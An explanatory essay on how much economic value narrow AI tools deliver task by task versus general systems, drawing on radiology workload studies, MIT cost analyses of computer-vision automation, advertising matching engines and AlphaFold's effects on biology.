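# Narrow tools and general automation: how much value can AI deliver one task at a time, and how fast does it displace work?

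## Tasks, jobs and two kinds of automation

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Economists usually study tasks first and then jobs. A task is one distinct piece of work, such as reading a scan or sewing a sole onto a shoe, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. Machines have usually taken over single tasks and left people to do the rest. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old argument about how much it is worth to automate one task at a time, because some AI systems do one thing very well while others can attempt almost any office work.

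### One job in pieces

A radiologist is a doctor who diagnoses and treats illness using medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. Reading the images is the best-known part of the job, but the US Department of Labor's task list, reproduced in Virginia Career VIEW's *Radiologists* (2025), also includes taking patients' histories, conferring with other doctors, instructing staff, monitoring image quality and treating complications such as oversedation during a procedure.

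The share of time radiologists spend on each of these tasks is less certain than the commonly quoted figure suggests. In autumn 2012 a trained observer followed 14 radiologists through about 154 hours of work at three hospitals in the Vancouver area. Yee (2013), in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*, reported that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 12.7% planning how to carry out scans that other doctors had requested. Another 43.8% went on work such as supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures, teaching and consulting with physicians, and the remaining 7.1% was personal time. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, averaged the Vancouver study with one that followed a neuroradiology trainee and put "perform and interpret the study" at 66.7% of working time.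 His category combines hands-on procedures with reading, which explains part of why his figure is higher than Yee's. A radiologist who neither teaches nor does procedures presumably spends more of the day on images than the Vancouver average.

Suppose, then, that a machine could read every image perfectly. It would free somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the radiologist's day, and the hospital would still need someone for the remainder. Existing and foreseeable software does less than that. Langlotz estimated what it might save on each task within five years:

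| Task | Share of working time | Assumed saving (base case) |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting studies | 66.7% | 20% from software that drafts reports; software that clears normal images without a radiologist saves a further 50% on mammograms and 40% on X-rays |
| Planning the scan | 5.5% | 60% |
| Talking with technologists and nurses | 3.9% | 30% |
| Talking with referring doctors | 3.3% | 30% from summaries of the medical record, and 30% from automatic alerts |
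| Talking with patients | 0.2% | 30% |
| Talking with other radiologists, answering questions about orders, other work | 11.2% | none listed |
| Personal time | 9.1% | none listed |

Langlotz treated the savings as independent and multiplied them. For mammograms, half the images never reach the radiologist and drafting cuts the time on the rest by a fifth, so reading time falls by 60% (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). Over the whole job, hours fall by only 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Several inputs are his own judgment, because no one has published measurements for them, and he regards the result as the upper end of what is likely.

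Employers can also redesign the job itself. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm divides among workers. After each step but the last, the firm either keeps the same worker or hands the work to someone else, so n steps allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ job designs (four for three steps, 512 for ten). Firms pay more for workers with all the skills a broad job requires, but dividing the work into narrow jobs adds the expense of coordinating hand-offs. AI reduces the skill and often the time that a step demands, since the worker may only have to check the output. Whether jobs then become broader or narrower depends on the size of those reductions relative to the coordination that remains. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on work by Garicano, Li and Wu that explains why some jobs are harder to split than others. AI can take over one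 component of a weak bundle and leave the person a narrower job, whereas the tasks in a strong bundle complement one another so closely that the job stays whole.

### Exposure and displacement

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could technically do, whether or not anyone uses it. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, produced the best-known measure by scoring American occupations against the abilities of large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Human and machine judges graded each task on the Department of Labor's lists, and the team added up the grades by occupation. By this test, 80% of US workers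 have at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

These percentages are not forecasts of job loss, though readers often take them that way. If a tool halves the time a task takes, a person still does the task, and a machine that can do a task may cost too much to be worth using. Robots can fold laundry, for instance, but a cleaner is cheaper. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) therefore applies a stricter test. It counts a task as exposed only if current technology could do a substantial part of it well enough, and cheaply enough, that typical employers in the country concerned would use less human labour on it.

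Exposure scores also depend on which model does the grading. Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work. Lund and colleagues conclude that task lists are least reliable for jobs that depend on judgment, relationships and unwritten knowledge. A cruder error is to mistake one task for the whole job. *Reconfiguring work* (2026), an article on radiology, attributes to this error the early predictions that radiologists would disappear, which commentators made after software matched doctors at recognising patterns in images.

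A more direct test is to give a machine the whole assignment and ask whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index does this with real freelance projects, such as a 3D model of a ring or an animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), the best model at the index's launch matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The Center also tested an automated judge, which gave two new models pass rates two to three times as high as the human evaluators did. This is a reason for some caution about exposure scores that rely on machine graders.

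Displacement is the loss of work to machines, whether through layoffs or through hiring that no longer happens. The second form is easy to miss because no one is laid off, and specialists disagree about whether it will happen in radiology. Langlotz expects no job losses over five years, despite the 33% cut in hours, because doctors keep ordering more scans. The volume of CT and other cross-sectional imaging nearly doubled in the past decade, while the number of radiologists barely changed. In one scenario in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), a contributor named Beger argues that more output per radiologist means fewer radiologists per department, as in every industry that has automated at scale, though those who remain would have a harder and more interesting job.

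The disagreement depends on whether scan volumes grow enough to offset the time AI saves. If each scan takes 33% less of a radiologist's time, volumes must grow by about 49% to keep the same number of people busy. Volumes that double every ten years grow by about 41% in five. So if hospitals adopted everything in Langlotz's model on schedule, growth at that pace would fall slightly short. His conclusion therefore depends on adoption being slower and patchier, as he expects. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), Deena Mousa found that demand for human radiologists was still climbing, at least up to 2025.

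### A specialised technology and a specialised use

A narrow tool is a machine or program built or deployed for one task or a small set of related tasks. Building a tool for a task is quite different from deploying one for it, and much confusion about the value of narrow AI comes from treating the two as the same.

In one case the technology itself is specialised. A protein-folding model takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein and predicts the three-dimensional shape it will fold into. It cannot draft a letter. Most radiology software is specialised in this way. A typical program, Mousa writes, looks for a single finding in one kind of image, such as nodules in a chest CT scan, and each further question needs another model. Some hospitals run platforms that manage dozens or hundreds of these programs, and the radiologist gets a list of separate answers with no overall description of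 the image.

In the other case the technology is general and only the use is specialised. A company might connect a language model to its customer accounts and instruct it to answer only billing questions. The customer sees a narrow tool, but the same underlying model may also be writing software for another firm. The model is a general system, meaning an AI system that people can use for many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it for each. OpenAI said in 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model fills in online forms, updates customer records, researches and summarises, analyses scientific data and builds websites, among other tasks.

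The two companies' costs differ most when they add a second task. To detect a new finding, a radiology company must collect new images, have experts label them and get a regulator's clearance. In the United States, even retraining an approved model requires a new approval. The billing company can add a task by writing and testing new instructions, but its costs are low only because someone else has already paid to develop the general model. So while profits from a billing assistant are good evidence that narrow deployment is profitable, they are weak evidence that AI developers could have stopped at narrow technology.

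Radiology now has both kinds. In Langlotz's base case, the specialised detection programs bring a 5% gain on X-rays and none on other images, partly because radiologists lose time dismissing false alarms. Report drafting, a single use of language models, brings 20%. The boundary between specialised and general tools is also moving in biology. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, relays an OpenAI result in which the company's general model GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes, and 35 of the 322 proteins that went on to laboratory tests (about 11%) attached to their intended targets. Whether GPT-6.2 is the better designer depends on how a specialised program would have done with the same targets.

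### General machine intelligence

A general system can attempt many kinds of task, whereas general machine intelligence means machines that can do all, or nearly all, economically useful tasks at least as well as people. In the limit case, machines do every such task more productively than any human.

Even then, people would not necessarily run out of work. For example, a machine might be able to read 60 scans or hold 30 consultations in an hour, while a doctor can read 6 scans or hold 10 consultations. The machine is better at both, but holding ten consultations would keep it from reading 20 scans, and would keep the doctor from reading only 6. As long as machine time is scarce, more scans get read if the doctor holds the consultations. Economists call this comparative advantage. It could leave some work for people, but it does not guarantee any particular wage. People might also keep paying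 to watch humans perform, as they do in chess, or insist that humans make decisions with moral weight.

### AI in December 2026

The leading AI systems of December 2026 are general-purpose but well short of general machine intelligence. Companies run them as agents, which take a goal and carry out many steps on a computer by themselves, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, with a wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours), and stronger models have followed. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks of that type but thought it unlikely that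 the model could fully automate AI research. METR's staff also asked models to devise new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are similarly uneven at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI set models some of its own employees' regular tasks, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would face. Their work on every task would still have been sent back for revision or rejected. Epoch has partly handed over one job, making basic charts. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also missed the employee standard, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

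### The question

Does AI have to reach general machine intelligence before it creates very large economic value or displaces a very large number of workers? Either can happen without the other. A tool that lets radiologists read twice as many scans may be worth a great deal and displace nobody, if doctors order the extra scans. A tool that does a clerk's work for slightly less than the clerk's wage displaces the clerk and adds almost nothing to output.

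One view is that general machine intelligence is unnecessary, because a small number of tasks account for much of the possible saving and narrow tools for those tasks can deliver it early. A second is that tasks depend on one another too closely for this to work, so the large gains come only when firms redesign whole systems of work around AI. A third is that most of the value has to wait for general systems that can do most work, because the tasks AI cannot yet do will limit the gains from automating the others.

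## The case for automating the most profitable tasks first

On the first view, a firm starts with tasks that take up a lot of paid time and are simple enough for a machine, then moves on to less profitable ones until automating the next task would cost more than it saves. Economists formalized this argument long before modern AI.

### The adoption rule

Joseph Zeira, an economist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built a theory of growth around this choice in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). An economy produces its output from many tasks, and once someone has invented a machine for a task, either the machine or a worker can do it. A firm uses the machine if it gives at least as much output per dollar as the worker does. If a machine turns out *m* units a year and costs *c* dollars a year to own and run, and a worker turns out *n* units for a wage of *w*, the rule is:

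m / c ≥ n / w

Suppose a machine costs $30,000 a year and inspects 90,000 parts, or three per dollar. A worker earns $50,000 a year and inspects 100,000 parts, or two per dollar. The firm buys the machine, even though the worker is faster.

*Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) uses a simpler version in which a worker and a machine each make one unit, so the firm only compares the machine's yearly cost with the wage. Firms automate every task whose machine costs no more than the wage, so as wages rise, they automate tasks that need more expensive machines. Countries with high wages therefore adopt more machines, which greatly widens the productivity gap between countries in Zeira's original model.

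The order of automation in this model depends only on the cost of the machines. All workers earn the same wage, so no task is automated earlier because its workers are expensive. The more familiar claim that firms automate tasks with high labour costs first is an extra assumption. Nakamura and Zeira also treat each task as a whole job. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a taxi driver also makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares, which a self-driving car does not do.

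The case also makes the simplifying assumption that a machine produces each unit at the same cost, whether a firm makes ten or ten million. Most of the cost of software, however, comes before anyone uses it, so a tool can be worth buying for a large firm but not for a small one.

### What a million-dollar tool is worth

Suppose a firm has 500 staff who each earn $80,000 a year and spend 10% of their time on Task A, so the task costs the firm $4 million a year in wages. A vendor offers a tool for $1 million that does 60% of the task and costs 5% of those wages, or $200,000 a year, to run. The tool saves $2.4 million a year in staff time, or $2.2 million after running costs, so the firm recovers the purchase price in about five and a half months.

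The numbers below are invented, but they show how quickly the result changes with task size and firm size.

| Who uses the $1 million tool | Yearly wage bill for the task | Net saving a year | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, 500 staff, Task A (10% of their time) | $4 million | $2.2 million | 5.5 months |
| The same firm, a similar tool for Task B (2% of their time) | $800,000 | $440,000 | 2 years 3 months |
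| One firm, 20 staff, Task A | $160,000 | $88,000 | 11 years 4 months |
| Fifty firms with 20 staff each, sharing one tool for Task A | $8 million | $4.4 million | 2.7 months |

The first two rows contain the best argument for this view. If the large firm buys both tools, Task A brings in five-sixths of the combined saving for half the outlay, and half a year's saving from Task A pays for the second tool. The firm doesn't need a system that can do the other 88% of its employees' work, and it finds out within months whether the purchase was a mistake. A task's leverage is the net saving from automating it relative to the cost of automating it, which a finance department would call return on investment. On this view, the sensible strategy is to automate the tasks with the highest leverage first.

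The last two rows show why a small firm may do best to wait for a vendor. No firm with 20 staff would build the tool itself, since the software would probably be obsolete before it paid off. A vendor that sells it to 50 such firms could charge each $40,000, twice its development cost per customer, and each firm would still recover the price in five and a half months.

The arithmetic assumes that an hour saved is worth an hour's pay, which is true only if the firm can cut paid hours or put the freed time to good use. It also assumes that the firm can automate Task A without disturbing the tasks around it.

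### Fixed costs and the size of the market

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied how many real tasks pass this kind of test in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. *Beyond AI Exposure* compares what American employers paid people to do visual tasks with what it would cost to build, train and maintain an AI system of equal accuracy.

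Their opening example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients by eye takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year. The cheapest system they considered, with free data and computing, would cost more than $120,000 a year to maintain. An industrial bakery with hundreds of workers might still save money with such a system. The minimum viable scale, their term for the size at which the average cost of the machine falls to the cost of the worker, lies between the two. If the $1 million tool in the earlier example lasts five years, and the firm discounts future savings at 5% a year, the minimum viable scale is about 50 staff.

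"Beyond AI Exposure" found 414 visual tasks in the Department of Labor's lists for private employers outside farming. These tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay, and firms could profitably automate only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

Cheaper systems help less than one might expect. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the share of work worth automating rose from 23% to at most 33%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. American visual work is spread across a huge number of small pockets, so each fall in cost makes only a little more of it profitable to automate. In their simulations, costs had to fall by a constant percentage each year to add a roughly constant share of tasks. If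 system costs fell by 10% a year, more than half of the work would still be unprofitable to automate in 2042.

Sharing a system between firms makes far more difference. If one system could do every instance of a task across the country, automation would be cost-effective for 88% of the wages. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors would reach that scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound scans, even though the official task list groups the two together. Firms may not want to hand over the images a vendor needs. Selling is also slow and expensive, with as few as one in five business software pitches ending in a sale. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the study team, therefore predicted automation in two phases. Firms would quickly automate the tasks where it was already profitable, and the rest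 would wait for lower costs or new business models.

The weakest input is the engineering cost. Svanberg and colleagues took it from a single forecasting project, which cost $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, and applied it to every visual task in the economy. If a typical project costs much less, the share of tasks worth automating rises, but their test with a small engineering team suggests that it would still be only about half at firm level.

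### Why a firm may stop at 60%

Svanberg and colleagues allowed firms only two choices, to automate a visual task or to leave it alone. But the tool in the example does 60% of Task A, and a person does the other 40%. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, worked out when it is cheaper to automate part of a task like this than to pay for a better tool.

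Li and colleagues first estimated what it costs to make an AI system more accurate. Firms usually take a ready-made model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. More examples, longer training and a larger model all reduce errors, but each addition helps less than the one before. AI researchers call these patterns scaling laws. Li and colleagues measured them by fine-tuning an image model in 80 configurations, with 2 to 500 categories to tell apart, 13 to 1,300 examples per category, and model sizes from about 7,000 to 88 million adjustable values. They then fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from these inputs.

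Accuracy is not yet money, so the next step turns it into hours of work. For this they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Suppose a worker must sort an item into one of eight equally likely categories. That takes three yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the possibilities. If the AI system narrows the eight down to two, one question is left for the worker, and the system has done two-thirds of the sorting. Workers also make mistakes, and a firm does not need the machine to be better than they are. The share of labour saved is therefore:

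r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI system finishes, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a competent worker finishes. If workers typically leave half a question unresolved, the system in the example saves (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.5), or 80% of the labour. When the system is as accurate as the worker, r equals 1 and the firm can fully automate the visual part of the task.

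According to the fitted curves, a small system already saves 80% of the labour on a yes-or-no judgment, and one with four times the data and about a hundred times the training computation saves 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same upgrade raises the saving from 35% to 75%. The last few points of accuracy are therefore not worth the extra data and computation on simple tasks, while complex tasks need much more of both before the system is much use.

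The firm then picks the accuracy at which one more dollar spent on the system saves one more dollar of labour. Finally, it checks whether the project costs less than having people do everything. Task A shows the possible outcomes. The build costs in this table are again invented, except for their steep rise, which the scaling laws imply. Running costs stay at 5% of the wage bill, and the totals cover five years without discounting.

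| Share of Task A the tool does | Cost to build | Net gain, 20 staff | Net gain, 500 staff | Net gain, 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.4 million | −$0.1 million | $6.6 million | $69.6 million |
| 60% | $1 million | −$0.6 million | **$10 million** | $109 million |
| 80% | $6 million | −$5.4 million | $9 million | $144 million |
| 100% | $25 million | −$24.2 million | −$6 million | **$165 million** |

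The firm with 500 staff stops at 60% automation because going to 80% would save another $4 million in wages but cost another $5 million. The small firm automates nothing. The firm with 5,000 staff pays for complete automation because it can spread the cost of the better tool over ten times as much labour. All three firms face the same technology at the same price.

The formula's assumption that working time shrinks in step with uncertainty has some support. Psychologists showed in the early 1950s that people's reaction time increases in proportion to the entropy of the choice they face. But those choices took a second or less, and reading a scan is a different kind of work. Li and colleagues also assume that the AI system and the worker are perfect substitutes, so nobody spends time checking the system's answers. Langlotz noted that radiologists lose time to false alarms. If that is common,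 the formula overstates how much time partial automation saves.

### What the estimates show

Li and colleagues applied the method to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. They asked 3,778 people who said they knew these occupations how often workers make mistakes, how often someone guessing blindly would, and how long each task takes. The language model GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgments each task contains and how much of the task is visual, and five researchers checked its answers. For instance, a light truck driver who inspects a vehicle makes about 20 yes-or-no checks, while a zoologist who identifies an animal makes one judgment among hundreds of species.

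If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay that goes to visual work, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing. The main obstacle is the engineering team, which Li and colleagues estimate would cost about $3.5 million over five years, whatever the accuracy. To recover that, a firm would have to be spending roughly $770,000 a year on pay for a single visual task, even if the system did all the work and everything else were free. At the rates in the earlier example, that means 96 people who each spend a tenth of their time on the task.

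Wider sharing changes the picture almost completely:

| Who shares each system | Share of visual-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Nobody (each firm builds its own) | 10.8% |
| All firms in a narrowly defined industry | 96.7% |
| All firms in a broad sector | 99.1% |
| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only where firms build separately. With one system for the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Among systems shared across a narrowly defined industry, even those that automate only part of a task do 93.4% of its visual work on average. So a firm that builds its own tool may well stop at 60%, but a vendor with thousands of customers has good reason to keep improving its tool until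 it does nearly all of the task.

The high figures are an upper bound because they assume that a task is the same in every firm that performs it, and they leave out the cost of finding customers and persuading them to switch. They also apply to a small part of the economy, since even with complete sharing, computer vision could profitably replace less than 4% of American pay.

Even when systems are shared across an industry, the complexity of a task affects how much time automation saves. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks, most with a handful of categories, and shared systems could take over nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but automation would save only 6% of their time, all of it through partial automation, because the systems would have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of plants or animals.

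### Value or technical ease?

A task could be among the most profitable to automate because its wage bill is large or because a machine can do it easily. Zeira's theory orders tasks by the cost of the machine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also orders them by difficulty for machines, including how hard it is to measure the quality of the work. In the MIT studies, the order depends mostly on the wage bill, partly because the studies assign every project the same engineering cost.

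Labour-market evidence is limited. Svanberg and colleagues' measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations between 2010 and 2020, compared with 10.7% for an earlier measure that ignored the cost of automation. Knowing which tasks were profitable to automate therefore added very little, at least for computer vision in a decade when few firms used it.

Anthropic (2025) analysed a million records from August 2025 in which other firms' software called on its general-purpose Claude models. The least-used 80% of task categories made up 10.5% of the activity, while tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 44%. This concentration fits the idea that much of the value comes from a few tasks.

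Price had little effect on which tasks Claude was used for. Groups of tasks that cost more to run were used more, and computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks. When Anthropic compared otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. This is compatible with the adoption rule, because a slightly higher fee is unlikely to change the decision to automate a task that costs cents in fees and dollars in wages.

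Firms seem to be held back by what the model can do and whether they can give it the information it needs. A programming assistant can read all the code it needs in one place, but a model that plans a sales campaign for an important customer may need to know things that only the account managers know. Tasks with longer outputs, which tend to be more complex, also needed disproportionately more background material. Anthropic's records show how often firms use the model, not how much they save, and cover only customers who already found it worthwhile. Still, they suggest that ease of automation, including easy access to information, determines which tasks firms consider, and that value matters mainly in choosing among those tasks.

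Wages give a similarly mixed picture. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports that in January 2025 the tasks people brought to Claude's chat service belonged to occupations that paid an average of $49.30 an hour, compared with an American average of $37.30. By February 2026 the average for Claude tasks had slipped to $47.90. The report attributes most of the decline to new, more casual users who asked about sports results and the weather, so it is weak evidence that people start with well-paid work and then move to less well-paid work. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and succeeded more often, which is hard to reconcile with a simple progression from valuable tasks to less valuable ones.

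Software development is both well paid and unusually easy for AI systems, so its dominance doesn't show whether value or ease determines which tasks are automated first. If ease were similar across occupations, value would matter more. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' judgments of AI output on tasks from their own fields, offers some evidence that ease is similar. Success rates rose by a similar amount in most job families, though they still varied among tasks of similar length.

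### When someone else has paid the fixed cost

The MIT estimates depend on the cost of building a separate system for each task, and a general model removes much of that cost. A firm that rents a language model pays by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. These are list prices for a fixed and now outdated level of ability, and an agent working through a long task can use many tokens.

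Suppose the 20-person firm could adapt a general model to Task A for $50,000 instead of building a tool for $1 million. With the same running costs, it would recover the money in about seven months instead of eleven years. Task B would then recover its cost too, in a little under three years, and so might dozens of smaller tasks that no vendor would have built a tool for. The firm might still begin with Task A, but the starting point would matter much less.

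Li and colleagues argue that their framework extends to language models because improving those models also becomes more expensive as they get better. That is true for whoever trains the model, but a firm that rents one does not choose its accuracy by paying for more data and computing, and it gets the improvements that the developer makes for everyone. Li and colleagues deliberately left very large models out of their calculations, noting that such models would trivially reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. Their case for partial automation is therefore much stronger for small, purpose-built tools than for the general models that many firms now use.

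Some customisation is still needed. Svanberg and colleagues described a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. No general model would have seen enough of those parts to name them, so the firm would have to supply the images. The researchers also expected specialised systems to survive because rising training costs would slow progress in general models, but that slowdown has not happened. Their point about data has held up better, since Anthropic found the same obstacle in its customers' use of Claude.

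Businesses that build Claude into their software mostly hand over whole pieces of work. Anthropic classed 77% of the records of this use as automation, mainly complete delegation, and 12% as collaboration between a person and the model. In Claude's chat service the split was nearly even. These businesses may still be automating only part of each task, because each record covers a single exchange and an employee may check or finish the result afterwards. A firm could delegate many pieces of Task A and still pay someone to do the remaining 40% of the task.

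## What narrow AI systems have delivered so far

Before the MIT studies estimated what narrow systems could save, a few such systems had already made a great deal of money, mostly by choosing which advertisement or product to show each person. The adoption rule fits these systems poorly because no worker had done the task before.

### Advertising and product matching

Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan described early commercial applications of AI as "narrow but extremely profitable" in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024). (GPT here means a general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, which spreads to many industries and needs further inventions in each.) At a conference that August, he roughly estimated that only a couple of dozen companies had outstanding applications, and that about 6% of American companies had an AI application their managers knew about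 (transcript in Technology Policy Institute, *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The two biggest companies with outstanding applications were Meta (Facebook's owner) and Alphabet (Google's owner). In the companies whose managers knew of no AI application, he said, somebody might be experimenting with a language model.

The most profitable systems match people with things to buy. The software predicts which advertisements or products each visitor is most likely to click on, and the site shows those. Each prediction earns very little, so the profit comes from volume. Suppose a platform shows a billion advertisements a day, people click on 1% of them, and advertisers pay $1 a click. The platform would earn $10 million a day. Better predictions that raised the click rate to 1.1% would add $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, enough to pay for a very large engineering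 team.

Bresnahan thinks early commercial AI does not fit the usual account of automation, in which a machine takes over a worker's task and the firm saves the wage. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he wrote that companies used AI on a large scale in two places, matching engines and user interfaces. These were core technologies in businesses with hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but machines did not replace people at the level of the task. Computers were already choosing advertisements, for example, and firms spent more on software, data and computing to do the same task better. Economists call this capital deepening, meaning more capital for each worker.

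In the invented example above, the average advertisement earns one cent. A person paid $20 an hour who took five seconds to choose each advertisement would cost 2.8 cents per choice, so people were never an alternative. A study that starts from the wages firms pay for a task, as the MIT studies do, would therefore put the value of automating this one at zero.

Workers can still lose out. Bresnahan argued that machines replace people at the level of whole systems. For example, when shoppers switch from a department store with sales staff to a website with a matching engine, the store needs fewer assistants, even though no program has taken over their tasks. The switch depends at least as much on what the customer gets as on cost. In the long run, he expected AI to work like earlier information technology, which slowly moved firms towards more capital, less labour and more skilled staff.

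The revenue belongs to the businesses that use the technology, and they would have sold some advertisements and goods with older software, so the gain from AI must be smaller. Some of the revenue probably also comes from moving sales from one shop to another, which is worth a lot to the winning shop and the platform but little to the economy. Bresnahan said he would not have chosen predicting clicks as the first problem to solve for economic growth. Companies started there because it was the most valuable to them.

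### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known protein-folding model, solved a famous scientific problem, and the company gave the results away.

A protein's shape determines what it does in the cell. Scientists can cheaply read the order of its amino acids from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that a single structure can take a laboratory months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published structures for about 130,000 different proteins, out of the hundreds of millions whose amino acid sequences they know.

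AlphaFold uses evidence from evolution to predict a protein's shape, because a computer cannot try every possibility. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so checking 10¹³ of them a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The model compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. When two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and many such clues rule out most shapes. Google DeepMind trained the model on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), the Nobel lecture by Demis Hassabis, who runs the company.

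The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually good because outsiders tested it blind. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the share of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions, and the assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to a laboratory result. Through 2016 the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

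The cost of laboratory work is a useless measure of AlphaFold's value. Its 200 million predicted structures would have cost $20 trillion to determine by experiment, at $100,000 each, but nobody would have paid for most of them. Hill and Stein found that laboratories went on determining structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. The number of papers reporting such experiments also held steady, including in leading journals.

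AlphaFold changed how the laboratories turned X-ray measurements into three-dimensional models of proteins. Researchers can start from the known structure of a similar protein, but for many proteins no such structure existed. They can now start from a predicted structure instead. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the probability of using a starting structure for these proteins rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the period, over half of these projects started from an AlphaFold prediction.

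Laboratories have good reasons to keep experimenting. Experiments can also go wrong, and Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* notes that researchers have more confidence in a structure when experiment and prediction agree. Hill and Stein add another possible reason, that established scientists simply prefer the work they trained for. Some signs of adjustment would not show in their totals. Hill and Stein found little evidence that laboratories had moved to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but a study they cite, by Qian, found a move away from proteins it predicts well. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that lead authors on protein-structure papers had more years of experience after AI arrived. That could mean fewer openings for young researchers, although a rise in average experience does not prove it.

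The clearest gain was in other parts of biology. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein used these as a comparison group, because a prediction added little to what scientists already knew about them. Research papers on the other proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to this group, and by more than 35% by 2024. In one case, biologists who study how zebrafish sperm and eggs fuse used AlphaFold to identify a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction, then confirmed by experiment that it plays one. Because the estimate is relative, some of the increase may come from researchers shifting from well-studied proteins to neglected ones, rather than from more research overall.

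Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research, which tests whether small molecules bind to a protein. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. But even with a protein's structure, researchers still have to show that the protein matters in a disease, find a molecule that acts on it, check that the molecule is not toxic, and run trials in people. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, has estimated that it made structural biology 5% to 10% more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026).

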